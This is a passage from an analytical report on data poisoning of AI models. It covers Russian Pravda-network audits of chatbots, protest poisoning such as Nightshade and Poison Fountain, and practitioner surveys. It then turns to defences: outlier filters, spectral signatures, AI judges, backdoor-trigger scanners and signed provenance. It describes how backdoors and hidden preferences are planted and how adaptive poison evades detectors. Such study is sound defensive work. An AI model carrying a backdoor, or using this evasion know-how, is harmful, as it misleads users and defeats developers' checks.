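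A later academic audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly to debunk the content. These references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are topics on which a search finds few reliable pages.

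The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard's audits put each false claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed a test of its safeguards, but this doesn't show that anyone has influenced which claims it presents as true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a similar effect of wording in tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in roughly a tenth of answers to neutral questions and a quarter of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

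The two audits also tested different claims on different sets of chatbots in different months, and companies change their chatbots often. A writer for UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, later tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot in what the writer calls an anecdotal test. Both chatbots dismissed the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. Alyukov and colleagues' audit is also small, and they describe it as preliminary. Neither 33 per cent nor 5 per cent is an estimate of how often ordinary users see Russian disinformation, because they rarely ask about these claims.

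Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also combine. A void explains why a chatbot uses a Pravda page it finds, but someone still has to publish that page, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes some of the chatbots' failures to false stories that had spread widely online and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

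Most of the visible evidence suggests that chatbots get Pravda content through live search. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has found that page in a search, whatever its training data contained. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes chatbot answers that used the network's content and cited its sites. It also found that Wikipedia editors had used Pravda sites as sources, which could carry the claims into training data. This is plausible, since Waight and colleagues found wording from Chinese state-coordinated media in an open training set and in the output of commercial models. Showing it for Pravda would require asking a chatbot the same questions with its search tool turned off, preferably comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing.

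### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, as a protest against AI companies. The most developed tool is Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. Shan and colleagues designed it to mislead image generators, which learn from captioned pictures (*Nightshade*, 2023). The method resembles Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label attack on image classifiers. For example, the program slightly alters a correctly captioned picture of a dog until its features nearly match a cat's. A generator trained on enough such pictures draws something like a cat when asked for a dog.

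The attack works because even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. In the dataset Shan and colleagues examined, more than 92 per cent of subjects each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of the pictures. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the pictures that Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, produced of a chosen subject. The damage spread to related subjects, and attacks on many subjects at once made the generator worse at producing pictures in general.

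These were laboratory results, and the small training set favoured the attacker. Shan and colleagues further trained finished generators on about 100,000 clean pictures mixed with the poison, so 100 poisoned pictures made up about 0.1 per cent of the new data. An attacker might need far more poisoned pictures for the same subject if a company trains on hundreds of millions of pictures.

People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial generator. A developer may never collect the altered pictures, or may filter them out. *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that recognises Nightshade's alterations with 99.98 per cent accuracy and can remove them. If developers instead discarded every picture that looked poisoned, many artists would achieve their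 aim of keeping their work out of the training data.

#### Poison Fountain and the Reddit groups

The organisers of Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of poisoned text, mostly computer code with logical errors and other bugs. On their website, they call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that one organiser claimed members work for major US AI companies. The same organiser argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

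Poison Fountain attacks pretraining data, but nobody has shown that its text has reached a training set or harmed a model. Landymore questions whether many sites will take part and whether companies will easily filter the text out. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code gives some reason to think that bad code can harm a model. But all of their training examples were insecure, whereas Poison Fountain's code would be a tiny share of what a crawler collects.

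One commenter in an online discussion, *Poison Fountain*, objected that many recent improvements in AI come from reinforcement learning, which poisoned web pages don't affect. The objection is reasonable for a campaign based on faulty code, because reinforcement learning on programming tasks rewards code that works. But reinforcement learning isn't a general defence against poisoning, since a backdoor planted in pretraining survived it in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

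The Reddit campaigns of 2026 had quicker and more visible results. One group, founded in January to poison AI, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, with details too absurd for any human reader to believe. For a time, the same date and cause of death appeared in the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary when people asked. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

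The false claim almost certainly came from retrieval, since such summaries draw on current search results, although AdNews says the model absorbed it.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. A day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a new model on it and release the model, so the stunt was not a case of training-data poisoning, despite the post's title.

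Marketers use the same weakness. Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews that the poison groups' methods are much like those of companies that publish material to get AI systems to mention their brands.

#### The protesters' reasons and the objections

Artists object that companies train models on their work without permission or payment and ignore requests not to collect it. Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a last defence against crawlers that ignore such requests. Thomson, a researcher on visual media, argues that poisoning may be better understood as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights than as a technical nuisance.

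In Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), three Monash University academics compare poisoning to sabotage by workers in past labour disputes, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. Citing the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that breaking the law can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice. They count threats to jobs, copyright, privacy and elections among the possible injustices. They also warn that protesters may be committing a crime under US or UK computer misuse laws.

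The main moral objection, which the essay itself raises, is that people trust AI systems too much, so successful poisoning may mislead users who had no part in the dispute. This objection applies much more strongly to some protests than to others. A user who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat can see the error at once, but people harmed by a false statement about a medicine or an election may never discover that it was false.

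TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that poisoning may harm systems other than the large AI companies' models it targets. Those companies clean and filter their data, while hospitals, banks and government agencies may use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article also argues that more false information online would worsen a problem that many critics of AI complain about.

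There are doubts about whether the protests can achieve their aims. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) describes how Google's AI summaries repeated invented facts about a cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. He accepts that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems, but doubts that they count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

Protesters also tend to overestimate what a small amount of poison can do. The essay in Stuff states that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size. Anthropic's research on poisoning inspired Poison Fountain, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. But the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment only planted a backdoor, so people who never typed its trigger would notice nothing. To make a model generally less useful, a protester needs to poison a meaningful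 share of its training data, which would take far more than 250 documents.

### What practitioners fear and what they have experienced

Surveys of practitioners can reveal attacks that never reach the news, but most measure practitioners' worries about attacks better than their experience of them. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and six chose model theft, the second most common answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may have influenced the answers. They also found that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked suitable tools for protecting their machine learning systems.

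These interviews show that companies worried about poisoning years before most of them used large language models. They can't establish how common poisoning was, because the question was about potential harm and 28 organisations are too few to represent industry as a whole.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they worried about and those they had encountered. Respondents worried about unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias introduced into their models. Those who already knew about machine learning security judged the threats differently from those who did not, so a survey's results depend partly on who answers it. The study found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had been exposed to attacks.

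*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by the same team, surveyed 271 practitioners to compare researchers' assumptions with real uses of AI. Each of the six most studied types of attack, including poisoning, was possible in some of the respondents' systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice.

Grosse and colleagues also looked for actual incidents. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) combines published reports with cases they collected themselves, for a total of 32 security incidents involving AI of any kind. That is very few for a technology in such wide use.

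A newer survey produced a very different result. In 2025 IO, a company that sells software for managing information security, surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US. It reported that 26 per cent of their organisations had suffered a data poisoning attack in the previous year.

The sample is large, but the figure is hard to believe if it refers strictly to data poisoning. Many companies use models that somebody else trained, so they have no training data to inspect. Even those that train their own would struggle to tell a deliberate attack from ordinary bad data. Respondents may have counted any corrupted data, false search results or malicious instructions to a chatbot, since the public often calls all of these "poisoning". IO also sells products to worried security managers, and it did not publish evidence of individual attacks that others could check. The survey is better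 evidence that managers believe they are under attack than that a quarter of them have had a model poisoned.

### Why confirmed attacks on large models are scarce

GZERO Media's *Warning*, an article about the research on Wikipedia snapshots, reported that researchers considered data poisoning mostly hypothetical. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a long study for an Israeli security institute, concludes that it is no longer hypothetical, but its four cases give this conclusion only limited support. Two of them are research. In one, Carlini and colleagues showed, without damaging Wikipedia or LAION, that an attack on them was possible. The other is a 2018 experiment on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The remaining two cases are Tay, where nobody knows how much the chatbot learned, and the Pravda network, where the visible effects came mainly through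 retrieval.

No public case, then, shows an outsider poisoning the pretraining data of a major commercial language model and changing its behaviour as intended. How much this proves depends on how often such attacks would come to light. Suppose attackers had poisoned 50 models, and each attack had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public. The probability that none did would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The public would most likely have heard of no attacks. Even with 300 attacks, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of this. But if half of all attacks became public, ten attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one known case.

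The real chance of discovery is unknown but probably low. A developer's usual tests can easily miss a backdoor, as they would have with Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents. Hershkovitz points out that an attacker could leave a backdoor dormant until a crisis, and that defenders meanwhile can't be sure whether a model is clean. Anand (2026) notes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred poisoned files can also escape detection because training sets are so large and varied.

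Outsiders can't search for poison in a dataset they can't see, and Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* gives the companies' secrecy as one reason why planted propaganda is hard to detect. Investigators have to work from the model's answers, but a false answer can also come from an unreliable page retrieved in a search, an honest mistake learned from the web, or fabrication by the model. Open datasets are easier to examine, but Carlini and colleagues' search of LAION-400M could still have missed a small attack.

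A company that finds poisoning has little reason to announce it, because disclosure could embarrass the company and help other attackers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that duty concerns serious harm. A company that removes poisoned documents before training, or finds a backdoor before anyone uses it, will usually not have to report it.

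There is also good reason to think such attacks really are rare. An attacker who poisons a pretraining set may wait months for a new model and can't know in advance whether the text will get past the filters. Someone who wants to spread a false claim can get it into an AI search summary within a day, see whether it worked and try again. Most propagandists, fraudsters and pranksters therefore have little reason to attack training data. Attackers who want hidden, lasting influence over a model, such as intelligence agencies, have the best reason to do so, and they would also take the most care to avoid discovery.

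## Tests of detecting and removing poison

A developer who has unknowingly accepted poisoned data can still remove it before training, damage it while preparing the text, or look for its effects in the finished model. All three methods depend on a measurable difference between poisoned and clean data. An attacker who knows what the developer measures can try to hide that difference.

### Removing outliers

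The simplest filters discard training examples that look unlike the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them on simple classifiers. The filters scored each example by one of the following:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- the same distance, counted only along the line joining the centres of the two classes
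- how badly a model trained on all the data fits it
- how much of it lies outside the main directions in which the data vary
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

Each filter discarded the most extreme 5 per cent of each class, while the attacker could add only three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones. Attacks from earlier research failed against these filters, and Koh and colleagues then designed new ones to get past them. Whichever filter the developer used, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3 to as much as 24 per cent, and that of a film review classifier from 12 to as much as 29 per cent.

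The attacks worked partly because poisoned examples can make one another look normal. A strange example has no near neighbours on its own, but it does when the attacker adds others like it. The filter based on neighbours did not reduce the damage the attacks did.

The attacker in these tests had unrealistic advantages, including knowledge of the clean data and the test set. Even so, one of the new attacks barely affected a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, which is consistent with the low upper limits on damage that Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated for the same images. The results still change how to interpret a reported detection rate, because a filter that catches every known attack may have been tested only on attackers who did not try to evade it.

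### Spectral signatures

A backdoor trigger can be as small as one coloured pixel, which hardly changes an image's distance from anything. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison in a network's features instead, meaning the numbers that its inner layers compute from an image. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
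2. Take all the images with one label and record the features rᵢ of each.
3. Subtract the average features r̄ of that class from each image's features.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Discard the images with the highest scores, repeat for every other label, and train a new network on what is left.

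Suppose an attacker adds a coloured pixel to some pictures of aeroplanes and labels them as birds. Only the pixel links these pictures to the bird label, so training makes the network's features respond strongly to it. The features of the altered aeroplanes therefore all differ from those of real birds in the same direction. If the altered pictures make up a share ε of the class, and their average features differ from those of real birds by Δ, they add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in that direction. If Δ is large enough, this is the direction of greatest variance, which step 4 finds.

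Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean images if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the two averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.1 per cent they must be about 77σ apart, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain when the poison is rare. The method can also work when the condition does not hold.

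The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the 16 runs they highlight, the backdoor worked on 74 to 99.9 per cent of images with the trigger before any poison was removed. One round of removal eliminated all the poison in nine runs and left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the worst. After retraining, images with the trigger fooled the network at most one percentage point more often than they fooled a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer.

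The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method discards one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 images to remove at most 250 poisoned ones. That loss is tolerable with 50,000 images, but the method also requires training the model twice, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

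The signature also depends on the kind of attack. *BadNets* and similar attacks give poisoned images false labels, which is why the network needs the trigger to classify them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on a clean-label backdoor, with 100 poisoned images in a class of 800. The researchers told the defender which class to check. The method flagged 135 images per test, but in most tests none of them was poisoned, and in the best test it found about half the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones on average, so by this measure the poisoned images usually looked more typical than the clean ones.

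### Filtering and rewriting text

Developers of language models already filter their training text for quality, and this stops some poison. A standard filter caught all the jumbled text in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment. But in Graf and colleagues' tests, planted comments in fluent English passed the Dolma 3 filters nearly as often as real ones. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because a comment is only a small part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added user text with more suspicion.

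Machine rewriting can damage poison without finding it. In Graf and colleagues' test, it removed nearly all the gibberish and broke up 99 per cent of the poison meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions, because that poison needed exact repetition. But about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

That survival rate may overstate the danger. Only 34 per cent of the documents still had the claim in question-and-answer form. In the same researchers' training experiments, passages without question-and-answer labels had no visible effect on the largest model after fine-tuning. Rewriting might therefore weaken some claims that it doesn't delete, but nobody trained a model on the rewritten pages to test this.

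A language model can also judge each example. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), participants in a shared reinforcement learning project trained on one another's answers, and some submitted malicious ones. A judge with 14 billion weights completely stopped two of three attacks. The third worked for about 50 rounds of training, and then the honest participants' models unlearned it.

An AI judge can only catch what is visible in the text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary fine-tuning data. In one example, they told a teacher model to love the United Kingdom and to answer everyday requests briefly. They deleted every answer that a keyword list or an AI judge flagged for any trace of the preference, then trained other models on the rest.

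The researchers first checked their defences on a standard backdoor dataset, where a word-frequency filter and an AI judge each caught all the poison. Neither caught more than 5.8 per cent of the new poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Without the description, the judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent of the poison, compared with 7.8 per cent of clean data. These low detection rates are less surprising because the researchers had already deleted whatever a similar judge noticed, which a real attacker could also do.

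The table shows the percentage of 50 answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never did so. The first column is a control in which the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Random removal | Judge told about the attack | Spectral signatures | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
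| Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 72 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 78 | 68 | 78 | 24 |
| Stalin | 59 | 55 | 65 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 36 | 52 |

Rewriting more than halved the effect for three of the four targets in this model. In the larger GPT-4.1, it lowered the figures by 6 to 25 percentage points. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both judging and rewriting marginal, which is too harsh on rewriting.

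Mixing in clean answers also weakens the attack, even without filters. In the main experiment, all the training answers came from the poisoned teacher. When the researchers added clean ones, the effect depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, not the number, so an attacker who could slip in only a few hundred poisoned answers would probably achieve little.

### Repairing a finished model

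Further training on clean data gradually weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one by training directly against its behaviour, but they knew what the behaviour was. Without that knowledge, training can fail to address the backdoor's behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites research at Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

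*DualSentinel* (2026) lists two other repairs: deleting the parts of the network most responsible for the backdoor, and merging the weights with those of a clean model. Choosing the right parts to delete is difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the response. Disabling certain other features did suppress the switch. The researchers knew which prompts to compare because they had planted the triggers themselves, whereas an auditor would first have to find the trigger.

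### Searching for an unknown trigger

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A cruder method, which tries words one at a time and ranks them by attack success rate, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and testing every two-word combination would take about 86 billion. Some triggers are a subject or a style of writing rather than particular words.

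Microsoft's scanner shortens the list of candidate triggers by extracting them from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and models with backdoors tend to memorise the poison especially well. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make it output fragments of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests them for signs of a trigger. These signs include the model's attention concentrating on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becoming unusually predictable.

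The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could set off a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, and attackers can train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

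In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response (88 per cent), and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For backdoors that produce insecure code, the paper reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

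This is the strongest result with a reported false alarm count, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. The rate matters because most models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models will flag about 11 models per 1,000. Only about one of those 11 will have a backdoor.

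Other scanners have more often mistaken clean models for poisoned ones. One described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three models with backdoors in a test but also labelled all five clean ones suspicious. Ordinary words can resemble triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) explains that words with a positive meaning push a model towards a positive verdict, as a trigger for that verdict would, and cites a method that reduces such false signals. Predictable output does not prove that a model has a backdoor either, because a clean model's answer to a simple factual question can be just as predictable.

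The scanner also relies on memorisation, which varies. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. In their own method, the auditor trains a model assumed to be clean to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads the prompts on which the two differ most.

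The method was tested on eight backdoors, mostly in models with about 7 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts all came first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, against 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The wider set included a few groups of prompts chosen for their closeness to the triggers, which helped. Even a clean model's ranking has prompts at the top, so a person still has to decide whether the differences mean anything.

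Detection methods vary greatly in how well they withstand an attacker who knows how they work. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor from their own method and could not do so without weakening the backdoor. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which examines the weights without running the model, was easier to evade. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in 0 of 16 cases when the attacker adapted. In eight of those 16 cases, the adaptation had no downside for the attacker, and the backdoor still worked every time.

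An auditor can look for a planted preference that has no trigger by asking the model about it. Draganov and colleagues put direct questions to models with a planted liking for Reagan, and an AI judge reported something wrong in every evaluation. It also did so in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

A developer who can't find the trigger in advance can still watch for it while the model is in use. Screening prompts is unpromising. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several security scanners, which detected almost none of the triggers made of ordinary words. Monitoring the model's internal activity has worked better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier could tell when a backdoor was about to act, without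 knowing the trigger. It scored above 99 per cent, meaning that it almost always rated a triggered case as more suspicious than an ordinary one. However, the models were built for the experiments.

### Whether poisoning favours the attacker or the defender

Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' research, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the model trained on it. If a scan of the model produces a likely trigger, the developer can search the training data for it, delete the documents that contain it and check what else came from the same sources. Detectors invented later may also catch poison published today.

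A filter could remove most of the poison from a dataset even if nobody could tell which of the flagged documents were poisoned. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean text. It will flag about ten million documents, of which 225 are poisoned. That is too many to check by reading, but the developer can discard them all and lose only 1 per cent of the data. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. False alarms therefore do much less harm in data filtering than in model scanning, where each one may lead a developer to reject a sound model.

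If a filter misses a tenth of the poison, the attacker can still get 250 documents through by publishing 2,500. The filter makes the attack ten times as laborious but doesn't prevent it. This calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of whatever the attacker writes. Koh's and Draganov's experiments show that a filter may catch almost none of the poison designed to pass it.

The defender's advantage from moving second therefore depends on what the attacker knows. Anyone can test text against the public Dolma 3 filters before posting it, although Graf and colleagues gained no significant advantage by doing so. An attacker can't test text against a filter that the developer keeps secret or adds after collecting the data.

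The advantage also belongs mainly to the developer. A company that downloads a finished model can scan its weights but usually can't search its training data. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has access to neither the weights nor the training data, so they can't run Microsoft's scanner.

Even the developer has little advantage in finding a plausible false claim that works without a trigger, because the claim reads like ordinary text and a scanner has no trigger to find. To remove it, the developer would have to check whether it is true.

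## Limiting who can contribute training data

A filter works only if poison looks different from clean data, and attackers who know the filter can often remove the difference. Limiting who may contribute avoids this problem. The argument for it has three steps:

1. To poison a dataset, an attacker needs a way to write to it, such as a page that a crawler collects, an expired domain, a labelling job or a feedback button.
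2. Any source that accepts material from strangers gives attackers such a way.
3. If the developer closes that source, or accepts data only from people it has vetted, attackers who relied on it can contribute nothing, however well they disguise their poison.

The third step is the weakest, because an attacker may move to another source. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a pretraining experiment with 250 documents, and an attacker might be able to supply that many through one source that is still open. Closing 90 per cent of a developer's open sources therefore does not necessarily remove 90 per cent of the risk.

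### Approved sources and vetted labellers

An approved list of websites keeps out pages that an attacker sets up to poison the training data. Licensing data gives the developer a contract with a named supplier, whom it can question and hold responsible. Sherman recommends a "Know Your Supplier" policy, in which a developer also checks how well its suppliers protect their own data. These measures don't help if an approved supplier accepts text from strangers, as a newspaper does when it publishes readers' comments. An approved domain can also expire and pass to a new owner, so the developer has to keep checking the list.

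Carlini and colleagues point out that choosing which domains to trust is ad hoc at best. They suggest instead accepting an image and caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site, but might not stop one with a network of sites like Pravda. It would also exclude accurate information that only one site has published.

Vetting labellers is meant to stop label flipping. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a data collector working for a foreign intelligence agency who labels a fighter jet as a passenger jet. Background checks might miss such a person, but a developer can also have several people label each item.

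In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, hostile annotators had to supply about 5 per cent of the ratings to plant a general backdoor in a chatbot. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators are hostile, but two others, picked at random, also rate each pair of answers and the majority decides. A hostile annotator then gets their way only if at least one of the other two is also hostile, which has a probability of

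1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098.

The poisoned share falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The developer has to pay for three times as many ratings, and the method fails if attackers can choose who else rates their examples.

### Signed records of provenance

A provenance record helps only if an intruder can't rewrite it unnoticed. Developers can prevent this with digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a system of this kind for a dataset of sound recordings:

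1. Compute a cryptographic hash for each example from its identifier, its label and its files.
2. Combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash stands for the whole dataset.
3. Sign that final hash and publish it in a log that allows additions but no changes.
4. Recompute it before training, and stop if it does not match.

Changing one label changes the final hash. Because of the tree structure, checking a single example takes only about log₂ N hashes for a dataset of N examples, or about 20 for a million.

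Signing training data stops an intruder or employee from secretly altering it in storage. It does not protect against poison that was in the dataset before the first signature, but a record of who contributed each example can still limit the damage. If the developer later finds a poisoned example, it can look up everything else from the same contributor, although this will miss any examples the attacker submitted under other identities.

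Few datasets have such records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit that found missing or ambiguous information about licences and authorship across widely used collections. The standard formats for listing a program's components can't fully record a dataset's history either. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), SPDX can store file hashes but has no structured way to record versions of a dataset, while CycloneDX can list revisions but has no systematic way to link a dataset to the models trained on it. The paper proposes a format, also called TAIBOM, that adds signed declarations of the training data.

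### Fingerprints, snapshots and comments

Published hashes prevent split-view poisoning only if the hash function is secure. Lohn found that machine learning libraries often used MD5, which had been broken about 15 years earlier. With MD5, an attacker can create a harmless file and a malicious file with the same hash, contribute the harmless one, and later replace it with the malicious one.

Checking hashes also discards images that changed innocently, which make up more than half of those still online in CC-3M. Hashes protect users only if the dataset's maintainer is honest, so Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each dataset's contents. With a log, a compromised maintainer can't give one user a different list without others noticing.

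Frontrunning needs a different defence, because the false edit is already on the page when the publisher copies it. The publisher could copy articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on the English Wikipedia. If copying took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 10 per cent chance (2.5/24) of getting into the snapshot. The researchers calculated a 6.5 per cent success rate for well-timed edits when the order is predictable, but that is a deliberately cautious minimum, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much random copying would help.

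Delaying the snapshot looks more effective. The publisher copies each article, waits, and then applies any corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime. Only trusted editors' corrections count, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove accurate text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors reverse from 50 to 90 per cent, so a fifth as many would remain in the snapshot. The method works less well for rarely visited articles, languages with few moderators and falsehoods that look plausible to an editor.

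Comments under web pages need separate treatment, because quality filters score whole pages. A developer can delete comments before extracting the text or apply a stricter filter to them. Deleting comments removes little of the content of a news site, but on a forum the users' posts are the main content. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that let people post without an account. Website owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how often each visitor can post.

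### What government agencies advise

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend most of the measures above:

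- Use only authoritative sources as far as possible, and record where data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite.
- Have each person who changes the data sign the change.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, stop and audit the data.
- Publish hashes with datasets, and discard downloads that don't match.
- Consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems contain no data known to be compromised.

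They also advise curators to download listed content again from time to time and review any changes. This could keep some innocently altered images in the dataset, if the curator publishes new hashes for those that pass.

Their strictest advice is that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until there is some way to establish trust in it. They tell developers of large general-purpose models to make every effort to filter web data rather than stop using it, but concede that prescribing exact methods is impractical.

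The agencies also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. However, experiments by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, showed that extra clean data did little to prevent a backdoor. The advice is better suited to attacks that degrade a model's general performance, where the damage depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned.

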